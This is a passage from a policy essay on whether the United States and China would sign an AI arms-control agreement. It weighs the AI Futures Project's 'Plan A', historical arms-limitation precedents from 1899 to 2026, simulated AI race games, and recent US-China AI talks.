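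The two governments would sign for different reasons, and the United States would need a very strong one. In the earlier example, if the United States expected a share of 0.8 from a race, it would accept parity only if the risk of disaster were above 37.5 percent, while China, expecting 0.2, would accept parity at any risk. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), thinks it more likely than not that AI would turn on people under current conditions. By that estimate the United States should sign, but a president who put the risk at 15 percent would refuse.

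Kokotajlo also shares Katzke and Futerman's fear for American democracy. *AI 2040* therefore expects the strongest opposition to an agreement to come from the leading AI companies, which would gain the most power without one.

There is also reason to doubt that China would want a deal. A forum critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else, and asks why such a confident country would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history because of a US lead of perhaps eight months. Kokotajlo replied that his argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to want one. In general, he wrote, "the party falling behind will have more reason to want a deal". This is usually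 true for the parity terms of Plan A.

#### How the deal is supposed to hold

The two governments would take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. According to Alexander, the project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. However, the team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

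Plan A addresses the leading side's fear of leaks by having developers publish their training methods, so inspectors would have little left to steal. This makes verification easier, but Washington would still have to accept the loss of those secrets as part of the agreement.

Each country would put its new data centres within the other's reach to deter open cheating. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular permission from the rival. If one side broke the agreement, the other could destroy the violator's computing power without bombing its territory. Kokotajlo wants both countries to end up roughly where they were before the deal if it collapses.

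*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique, doubts that the threat would work in time. The plan holds back software while computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. A burst that would once have taken a year might take two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. A commenter objected that some experiments take time however many chips a laboratory has, so these times are probably extremes, but even a few days' delay in detecting a violation could matter.

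The critique's main concern is that the injured side would decide not to retaliate. Destroying the other country's data centres would invite the destruction of its own, a loss that would be enormous and certain. The exchange would also weaken China relative to the United States. In the scenario, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. After mutual destruction, each country would have only the chips it had kept in storage, and China would have a tenth as much computing power as the United States. An American threat to punish Chinese cheating is therefore more credible than a Chinese threat to punish American cheating, which leaves the trailing side with weaker protection when it already needs faster warning.

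If the agreement collapsed and neither side retaliated, only China would benefit. It would keep the published methods and the extra chips, leaving it much better placed to win a race than it is now. The US has to weigh that possibility before signing.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach the point of destruction. Radar gives early warning of a nuclear attack, but warning of an AI breakout might come from a panel of experts who disagree. Each government would also put much of its economy at the mercy of its main rival. Kokotajlo answered that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even if countries had to muddle through each dispute, and that he would welcome a better procedure.

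The project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. Washington could take that first step without a treaty or inspectors, but if China's progress depends mainly on its own engineers, the American lead would shrink while Washington waited for China to respond.

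## What past arms talks and simulated AI races show

Governments have faced similar choices over battleships, artillery and nuclear weapons. If a freeze suits whichever side expects to lose ground, that side should usually have been the one asking for it, whether it was ahead or behind. Testing this requires knowing what each government expected at the time. Memoranda and private remarks from before the outcome are better evidence of this than the outcome itself, because the loser may have been sure of winning, and better than public speeches, because governments had reasons to mislead each other.

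### Russia's call for a freeze, 1898 to 1899

In August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Muraviev, gave foreign diplomats a note from Tsar Nicholas II proposing a conference on armaments. The programme he circulated in January 1899 asked every country to stop increasing its forces and military budgets for a fixed term, and to introduce no new firearms or stronger gunpowder (Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament* reprints both texts). Russia wanted a freeze and did not mean to reduce existing forces or disturb the balance of power, as Hawkins (1986) points out in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*. Many people nevertheless took the proposal for a plan to disarm.

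According to its official gazette, Russia had a peacetime army of more than a million men, against 589,000 for France and 585,000 for Germany, but spent only about two-thirds as much on each soldier as Germany did. Germany and France had also just re-equipped their armies with better artillery, which Russia had yet to pay for. A freeze would have preserved Russia's advantage in numbers and spared it from having to match their spending.

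*New Light on the Peace Conference* (Wairarapa Age, 1907), a newspaper story taken from a London correspondent in St Petersburg, describes how the idea for the conference began. The war minister, General Kuropatkin, noted that Russia and Austria would both have to buy the new guns and would then be back where they started. He suggested that both do without. The finance minister, Sergei Witte, objected that Austria was sure to refuse and that the request would reveal how weak Russia's finances were. He proposed an appeal to all the powers instead. The story is second-hand and appeared nine years after the events, but its account of the motive matches what other governments suspected at the time.

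Witte was right about how a request would look. Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed the proposal as an attempt to relieve the "heavy drain on the resources" of an empire that could not keep up (Hucker, 2015, *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy*). Chinese commentators read Washington's interest in an AI summit in much the same way. Britain's War Office instead worried that the talks were a ruse to reduce British naval strength until a coalition of other powers could challenge it. The conference set up a court of arbitration but did not agree to limit armies, navies or budgets.

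### Britain's offers to Germany, 1907 to 1914

In the naval race before the First World War, the leading side, Britain, asked for limits. It slowed its own shipbuilding in 1906 and raised the subject at the second Hague conference in 1907, but Germany would not discuss it. The Kaiser bluntly refused again in August 1908, when Sir Charles Hardinge, a senior British diplomat, brought it up during a royal visit.

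At that point Germany had reason to expect to gain. The British battleship *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made all earlier designs obsolete and so wiped out Britain's existing advantage (Sandhaus, *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*). Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed the German programme, aimed for two large warships to every three British ones, or 40 percent of the combined total (Bönker, 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). He thought a fleet of that size would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal.

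Germany never reached the target. Britain launched 29 of the new ships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany launched 17, according to Maurer (2014). In 1914 Britain had 45 in service or under construction and Germany had 26. Germany's share of the two countries' combined total was 37 percent in both cases, so years of heavy spending had hardly changed it.

British leaders expected to stay ahead of Germany at sea, but they disliked the cost. Bönker attributes their interest in an agreement to a wish to keep a clear superiority as cheaply as possible. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then the navy minister, proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain would cancel five large ships if Germany cancelled the three it planned for 1913. Five to three was close to the ratio of the two fleets, so the offer would have left the balance between them about the same. In 1913 he offered to drop four ships for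 Germany's two, which he said would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

By this yardstick, the German refusal looks odd. Suppose, as an invented figure, that racing lowered each side's payoff by 0.05 of the prize, with no risk of disaster. A Germany confident of reaching 40 percent would then value racing at 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, less than the 0.37 it would keep under a freeze. It should have refused only if racing lowered its payoff by less than 0.03. Germany's treasury officials did want to cut the naval budget, and one treasury secretary resigned in 1912 over the increases.

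Germany also set a condition for an agreement when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin for talks in 1912. It asked Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. The thesis *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War* argues that Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg dropped his demand for absolute neutrality and would have accepted a pledge that lapsed if Germany was the aggressor. Britain refused that too because, although it wanted an agreement, it was not willing to give up the freedom to help France.

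Expectations about the race explain the early refusals better than the later ones. By the spring of 1914 even Tirpitz had concluded that building more ships would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead, yet the Kaiser pushed for more. Maurer gives several reasons for the refusals that were unconnected with the naval balance. The Kaiser took the holiday proposal as a personal affront and called an earlier demand for limits an insult to the German people. Tirpitz feared that the proposal would encourage opponents of the fleet in the German parliament, and a pause might also have put shipyard workers out of a job. In *England and the German Fleet*, part of his memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) claimed that he had kept the talks going until he saw that the British were not serious. That is hard to believe, because in 1913 he instructed the naval attaché in London to warn that the proposal could only harm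 relations.

Historians disagree about Churchill's sincerity. Bönker regards the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda. Maurer thinks Churchill was sincere, and cites the German ambassador, who reported the same to Berlin. Fear of cheating was not the obstacle. Battleships took years to build, and Keefer argues in *Great Britain and naval arms control* that naval attachés could easily have monitored their construction.

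### The Washington Naval Treaty and Japan's exit

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers immediately stop building battleships, and he named the ships he wanted scrapped. The 1922 treaty set the tonnage of American, British and Japanese capital ships, the largest warships, in the ratio 5:5:3.

The United States seemed to have the least reason to seek arms limits, because it was the rising power. President Wilson's 1919 plan would have added more than 50 major warships and put the American fleet ahead of Britain's, according to the U.S. Navy. But voters had rejected Wilson's programme, and his successor, Warren Harding, saw political advantage in arms limitation. The Americans were therefore offering to give up ships that Congress might never have paid for. Britain feared being drawn into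 a worldwide arms race if the conference failed, according to a telegram from its foreign secretary cited in Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*.

This is the most useful precedent for an unequal AI deal because Japan accepted a permanently lower position. Its navy calculated that it needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, American planners offered 60 percent because they had reached a similar figure. The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, overruled his own officers' protests. In a message he dictated during the conference, he reasoned that Japan could not fight without money and that only the United States could lend it enough. He expected Japan to fall further behind in an open race.

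As compensation, Kato also obtained a ban on new fortifications on specified American, British and Japanese possessions in the Pacific, so the larger American fleet would have had no strong base near Japan. The ban was worth more to Tokyo than the extra ships might have been, because it affected the war the Japanese navy was planning for. An AI agreement that gave China a lower cap on chips would probably need a similar concession that reduced what the US could do to China with its advantage, and a trade deal might not be enough.

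The Washington Naval Treaty lasted 14 years. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace opposition to the treaty within Japan's navy, which was strongest on the Naval General Staff and peaked in the early 1930s. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. In January 1936 its delegates walked out of talks on a replacement.

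Scholars still disagree about why Japan left. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that leaving was strategically rational for the navy. In March 1934 the US Congress had authorised building up to the treaty limits, which would have ended the advantage Japan had while the United States built less than it was allowed. Oh (2025) emphasises prestige. When an American diplomat suggested in 1934 that Japanese anger at the ratio rested on a misunderstanding, Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo answered that the real cause was the American Immigration Act. He said the Japanese public saw that law as branding them an inferior race, and saw the same insult in the ratio.

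Both explanations fit what happened in Washington and London. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders made little effort to save the treaty because they were convinced they could beat Japan in a race. Japanese naval leaders also preferred a race. All three governments had accepted the treaty when they feared the cost of competition, but it collapsed once each side thought it could do without a deal.

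### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting all dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The authority would own or control uranium, reactors and enrichment plants everywhere, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

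American estimates of the US lead in atomic weapons differed greatly. In September 1944 two of the government's chief scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. Support for international control was strongest among the scientists and officials who expected the lead to be short.

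Baruch's terms would still have kept the United States ahead for some time. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories and forgo its own programme before the Americans gave up their weapons. Even afterwards, American scientists would have had knowledge of how to build a bomb that Soviet scientists lacked. Moscow instead proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing bombs first, with inspection later.

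The Soviet government expected to catch up. Notes by Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of its atomic bomb project, record Stalin telling him in January 1946 to work on a broad scale with the full support of the state. Kurchatov's first reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan for international control of atomic energy, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, close to the scientists' estimate.

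A trailing side that expected to catch up refused a freeze, which fits the argument about trends. But Stalin would probably have rejected foreign inspectors even if he hadn't expected to catch up. He ran a closed country, and inspectors would have shown the Americans where its industry was and how badly the war had damaged it. We can't separate these two motives using this case.

### Missile defence and multiple warheads

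SALT I, the US-Soviet strategic arms talks of 1969 to 1972, is more informative because each country led in different weapons.

In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit defences against ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union was already building such a system around Moscow, while the United States had deployed none. Kosygin replied that defence was moral and offensive weapons were the problem. In 1969 the Senate narrowly approved an American system with more advanced technology. Soviet negotiators then became keen on limits and would have settled for a treaty on defences alone. The 1972 treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one.

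The roles were reversed on missile launchers. The interim agreement signed at the same time froze land-based launchers at about 1,600 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. This left the United States with fewer launchers, but it stopped a rapid Soviet build-up that Washington had no programme to match. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June 1972 to judge the freeze by what it prevented rather than what it preserved.

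The agreement left out multiple warheads, which let one missile strike several targets. The United States had begun testing them in 1968 and started deploying them in 1970, while the Soviet Union had tested none. In the spring of 1970 Washington proposed to ban both testing and deployment, with on-site inspection, which would have stopped the Soviet programme before its first test. Moscow proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up on the technology while the Americans dismantled what they had. Each proposal favoured the side that made it, and neither was adopted.

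The Soviet Union tested its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973. They were larger than American missiles and could eventually carry more warheads, which put American land-based missiles at risk. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder about a world where both sides had these weapons while there was still time to prevent it. Officials in Washington had treated their head start as an advantage to keep and underestimated how soon the Soviet Union could use the same technology. A US lead of several months in AI may carry a similar risk if China can follow as quickly.

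#### Reykjavik, 1986

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States kept its new missile-defence programme in the laboratory for ten years, but President Reagan refused.

A week before the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev warned colleagues that without a deal they would be pulled into an arms race they would lose, because the country was already at the limit of what it could do, according to notes by his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. Reagan thought his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, would succeed and offered to share the results. Gorbachev did not believe him, pointing out that Washington would not even share equipment for dairies. A rival has little reason to trust a promise of future technology from a leading side that already restricts its access to technology, and any American offer to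 share AI with China would face the same problem.

The deadlock ended in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to missile defence as a condition for an agreement on medium-range missiles. The two countries signed that agreement in December. Soviet scientists had been arguing that cheap countermeasures could defeat the American defence system. Once the system looked less decisive, Moscow no longer needed to stop it before making a deal.

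### China's own record

China has trailed in nuclear weapons since it began building them, so its conduct there is the closest precedent for what it might do about AI.

#### Refusing one test ban and signing another

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the partial test ban in August 1963, before China had tested a nuclear bomb. On 31 July, China's government had called the treaty a fraud and proposed a world conference on destroying all nuclear weapons. The treaty would have stopped newcomers from testing in the open air, the simplest way to start, while letting the three signatories keep testing underground. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

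Ideology and the quarrel with Moscow also made Beijing hostile to the treaty. But France, an American ally, rejected it too. France had little in common with China except that its nuclear program was also at an early stage, and it kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

China carried out six nuclear tests between 1994 and 1996, while diplomats were negotiating a treaty to ban them completely. The tests helped it develop smaller warheads for new missiles. It announced a moratorium after the last one, on 29 July 1996, and signed the treaty in September. China had conducted 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so the treaty left the Americans with far more data, and with better computers for using it.

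The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has argued that this was a real sacrifice, made in large part to protect China's image, since Beijing did not want to be the country that blocked a popular treaty. A simpler explanation is that Beijing already had the warhead designs it needed. France also ran a last series of tests, in 1995 and 1996, before it signed. Neither explanation fits a simple rule that a trailing side refuses to stay behind. China seems to have accepted a lower position once it judged its own weapons good enough.

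That would matter for AI if Beijing would consider some level of capability good enough. A small nuclear arsenal can still deter a large one, but nobody knows whether a country with somewhat weaker AI could protect itself in the same way. A government that thought the winner would take everything would have no good-enough level to aim for.

#### Staying out of limits on warheads

China has also declined to join American and Russian limits on the size of nuclear arsenals. In July 2020 its chief arms-control diplomat, Fu Cong, said China would be happy to take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. In 2024 China suspended arms-control talks with the United States to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan.

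The size of the arsenals explains much of this. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives this difference as the reason China has less motivation to accept limits. A freeze would hold China at about an eighth of either rival's total. The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, so Beijing has a further reason to wait.

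China showed no interest in joining New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, even though its equal limit of 1,550 deployed warheads per country was well above China's entire stockpile. China relies partly on secrecy to protect its smaller force, and the treaty required inspections and data exchanges. If Beijing treats AI the same way, an equal limit on computing power may not be enough to bring it into an agreement unless inspections reveal little.

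#### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. New START had expired in February, and Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. China's Foreign Ministry said the three leaders agreed to pursue dialogue on nuclear risks (EconoTimes, *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), they also issued what Chinese state media and the Kremlin called a peace declaration, with a commitment to uphold strategic stability.

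China was newly willing to talk in this format, but it accepted no ceiling. Lotz (2026) wrote in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that the summit "did not immediately yield concrete breakthroughs". The declaration's best-known line, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, repeats one that all five recognised nuclear powers endorsed in January 2022. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told AP that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

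Beijing has therefore been more willing to discuss nuclear dangers than to limit its arsenal, and the 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons follows the same pattern. Trump and Xi were warm toward each other but still disagreed over technology. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they met separately that day amid fresh friction over American restrictions on AI chips.

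### How well the cases fit

| Case | Who wanted the limit | What that side expected without it | Who refused | Fit with the argument about trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague, 1899 | Russia, ahead in men, behind in guns and money | To fall behind in weapons | Germany, Britain | Good |
| Naval race, 1907–12 | Britain, ahead | To stay ahead at great cost | Germany, which hoped to gain | Partial |
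| Naval holiday, 1913–14 | Britain, ahead | To stay ahead at great cost | Germany, no longer gaining | Poor |
| Washington, 1922 | United States, rising | Little money from Congress | Nobody; Japan accepted less than it asked for | Poor for the US, good for Japan |
| Japan's exit, 1934–36 | Britain and the US, mildly | To win a race | Japan, which wanted to build freely | Good, but prestige also explains it |
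| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, ahead | To lose its monopoly, sooner or later | Soviet Union, expecting to catch up | Good, but so is fear of inspection |
| Missile defence, 1967–72 | US first, then both | A costly race, with the US later ahead | Soviet Union, until 1969 | Good |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | United States, behind in launchers | To fall further behind | Nobody | Good |
| Multiple warheads, 1970 | Each on its own terms | US to keep its lead, Soviets to catch up | Both | Good |
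| Reykjavik, 1986 | Soviet Union, behind | To lose the race | United States | Good |
| Test ban, 1963 | US, Britain and Soviet Union, ahead | More nuclear states | China, France | Good |
| Test ban, 1996 | Most states; China signed while behind | For China, pressure and a worse image | None of the five nuclear powers | Poor |
| Warhead limits, 2020–26 | United States, ahead | China to keep growing | China | Good |

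The number of cases that fit makes the argument look stronger than it is. Each race had several trends at once, and someone who knows the result can usually find one that matches it. Russia in 1899 was ahead in soldiers and behind in artillery. If it had refused a freeze, a historian could have explained the refusal by its growing population. The cases are also famous ones, and several involve the same two countries. They are better evidence that a lead alone does not decide who asks for an agreement than for any theory of what does. Britain asked while ahead in 1912, and the Soviet Union asked while behind in 1986.

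Cost is the most serious rival explanation. Russia in 1899, Britain in 1912, Japan in 1921 and the Soviet Union in 1986 all worried about paying for a race, and so did many American voters in 1921. Cost explains the British offers better than fear of being overtaken does. The two explanations often overlap, because a country that runs out of money will also fall behind. Private investors pay for most American AI development and expect a profit from it, so a shortage of public money gives Washington less reason to seek limits on AI than it did to seek limits on battleships in 1921.

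Domestic politics better explains when a deal becomes possible. Harding needed a popular cause, and Tirpitz had enough influence in Berlin to block agreements that successive chancellors wanted. In both cases, the country's position in the race stayed much the same whoever won the argument at home, so a forecast based only on the balance of power would have missed the effect of domestic politics.

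Prestige made unequal terms harder to accept and to keep. The 5:5:3 ratio was public, easy to remember and easy for Japanese opponents to attack. A published cap of six million chips for America and four million for China would have the same weakness, even if both governments gained from it. Terms that are equal on paper but affect the two countries differently might last longer. Prestige cannot explain everything, though, since Japan signed in 1922 despite its pride.

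### Simulated AI races

No two governments have yet negotiated limits on decisive AI, but people have role-played such negotiations. The largest published set of games is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and companies racing towards what its designers call radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

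Players usually form four teams: the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. In each turn, which stands for two years, a team chooses two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort. The teams choose without knowing what the others are doing and can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then works out the results, often with dice. Companies advance through four levels of technology, and a final roll helps decide whether the most powerful AI is safe. Most games had eight to 12 players.

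Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it was complying, and usually at least one with substantial research capacity was not. Negotiations often began only when one side was about to succeed, and usually failed under time pressure. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader. The best results came when players recognised the danger early and built trust over years before agreeing to a treaty with strong verification.

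No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI for safety reasons, although the facilitator offered that option in almost every game and many players worked on AI risk or were training to do so. This suggests that concern about disaster in general may not last once a team is about to win.

The games provide little evidence about which side asks for a deal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the typical treaty as led by both governments and supported by the companies. Players acting as China tended to prioritise safety and behaved more consistently than those acting as the United States, whose policy could change after an election. But the players came mostly from Europe and America and were less comfortable portraying Chinese leaders than Western ones, so their behaviour shows how such people imagine Beijing rather than how Beijing would act.

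The game's design also produces some of the results. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments intervened, so it isn't surprising that governments were usually too slow. They deliberately made progress faster than they expected in reality, which left less time to negotiate. The rules reward teams for gaining power over the others, which encourages secrecy and late attacks. All three facilitators helped create the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games and relied mainly on memory for the rest.

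Other exercises have the same limits. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, but the scenario is a single story and doesn't show how often players made a deal. A better test would randomly assign which team leads and what forecast each team is given, then record who proposed an agreement and on what terms.

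## What Washington and Beijing have asked for since 2024

The real negotiations are a weaker test than that, because the United States has been ahead throughout. But each government publishes its own account of a meeting, and the differences between the accounts show what each government wanted credit for and what it preferred to leave out.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue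 After Trump Visit*. Diplomats often use "candid" to mean that the two sides disagreed.

In August 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, agreed to arrange a second round of the intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports. It did not take place while Biden was in office.

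In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this commitment in 2022, along with Britain and France, so Beijing moved further by accepting a position it had not taken before. The statement did not require either side to give up weapons or accept inspections.

### Rival plans, July 2025

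The dialogue lapsed when Trump returned to office. A former official who had urged the incoming team to continue it recalls in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the team's view was "far more laissez-faire" and that its members showed little interest.

The two governments set out competing programmes instead. The American AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for the United States to enforce export controls more strictly, sell complete American AI systems to allies, and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

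Neither plan asked the other country to accept a limit on its developers. Washington sought customers among its allies and Beijing sought members among developing countries, each trying to enlarge its own share of AI's benefits. China has had some success, since Asia Times reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at the same conference a year later.

### Beijing, May 2026

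By the spring of 2026, Washington wanted to talk to Beijing about AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* reports that before Trump's visit to Beijing, officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel because Claude Mythos had alarmed both governments. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication on AI like those it already had in other areas. American officials especially wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal gangs and terrorist groups.

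The White House's account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), nevertheless does not mention AI. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and Chinese promises on rare earths. China's Foreign Ministry announced the AI dialogue on 19 May, four days after Trump left.

The leaders may have agreed on something even if one government left it out of its account. The same American fact sheet recorded agreement that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out that Chinese statements affirmed neither. Each government publicised what it wanted its audience to notice, which suggests that Beijing was keener than Washington to be seen agreeing to AI talks, although Washington had been looking for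 a channel before the summit.

Around the time of the visit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also wrote a memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)).

### Washington, September 2026

Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the next meeting as the first official talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term. Bessent led the American side. The talks took place alongside trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported them as part of those negotiations. This made it easy for either side to link AI to tariffs or chips.

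Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. The two governments then published almost identical sentences about the outcome, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence, or SI | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | Established | Both sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
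| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use the term. This difference is harmless in a hotline, but in a treaty limiting superintelligence it could leave the two governments disagreeing about what they had promised.

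Beijing's longer accounts contain requests that are not in the shared sentences. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which was probably a complaint about export controls and accusations of theft. He also wanted them to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control.

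Two days later, in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang Yi attributed the remark about not guarding against each other to both presidents, rather than to Xi alone. If Trump did endorse it, his administration's new chip restrictions in November were hard to reconcile with it.

The two sides also meant different things by fairness and reciprocity. The White House used both terms in the title of *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the administration mostly applies them to trade. Wang said fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", and he defined reciprocity as neither side standing above the other. Applied to AI, his definitions would rule out the American aim of winning the race and would suit a parity deal much better than a freeze.

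Trump conceded very little. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that the meeting produced "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. The incident channel was Washington's own proposal and did not require American companies to change what they build.

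### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before the next summit, Bessent and the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner in New York. Bessent said the United States had begun the dialogue "at President Trump's direction", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Xie asked for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Bessent wanted a narrow exchange about AI's dangers, while Xie presented technology as part of a broader improvement in relations.

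Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said at Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to "guard against safety risks" of AI and keep it under human control. The article attributes no remark about AI to Trump. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump said publicly that regulation could hamper innovation.

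#### The "minimum guardrails"

Some reports nevertheless said that the two presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The claim comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said that both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and its quotations may have been translated out of English and back.

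Even if the quotation is exact, it describes only a shared sentiment, and Trump named no rule. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account. On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation intended to control or suppress the technology. The two remarks are compatible if "minimum" means a hotline and some shared testing methods, which the governments had already discussed.

The evidence for the tighter chip controls is stronger. BigGo Finance dates their announcement to 16 November, three days before the meeting, and Ng also describes new friction over American limits on AI chips. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, so both sides might prefer to start there.

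#### The November round and Miami

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the round as due. Neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but that was a meeting between presidents, and Xinhua's account does not mention a working session of officials.

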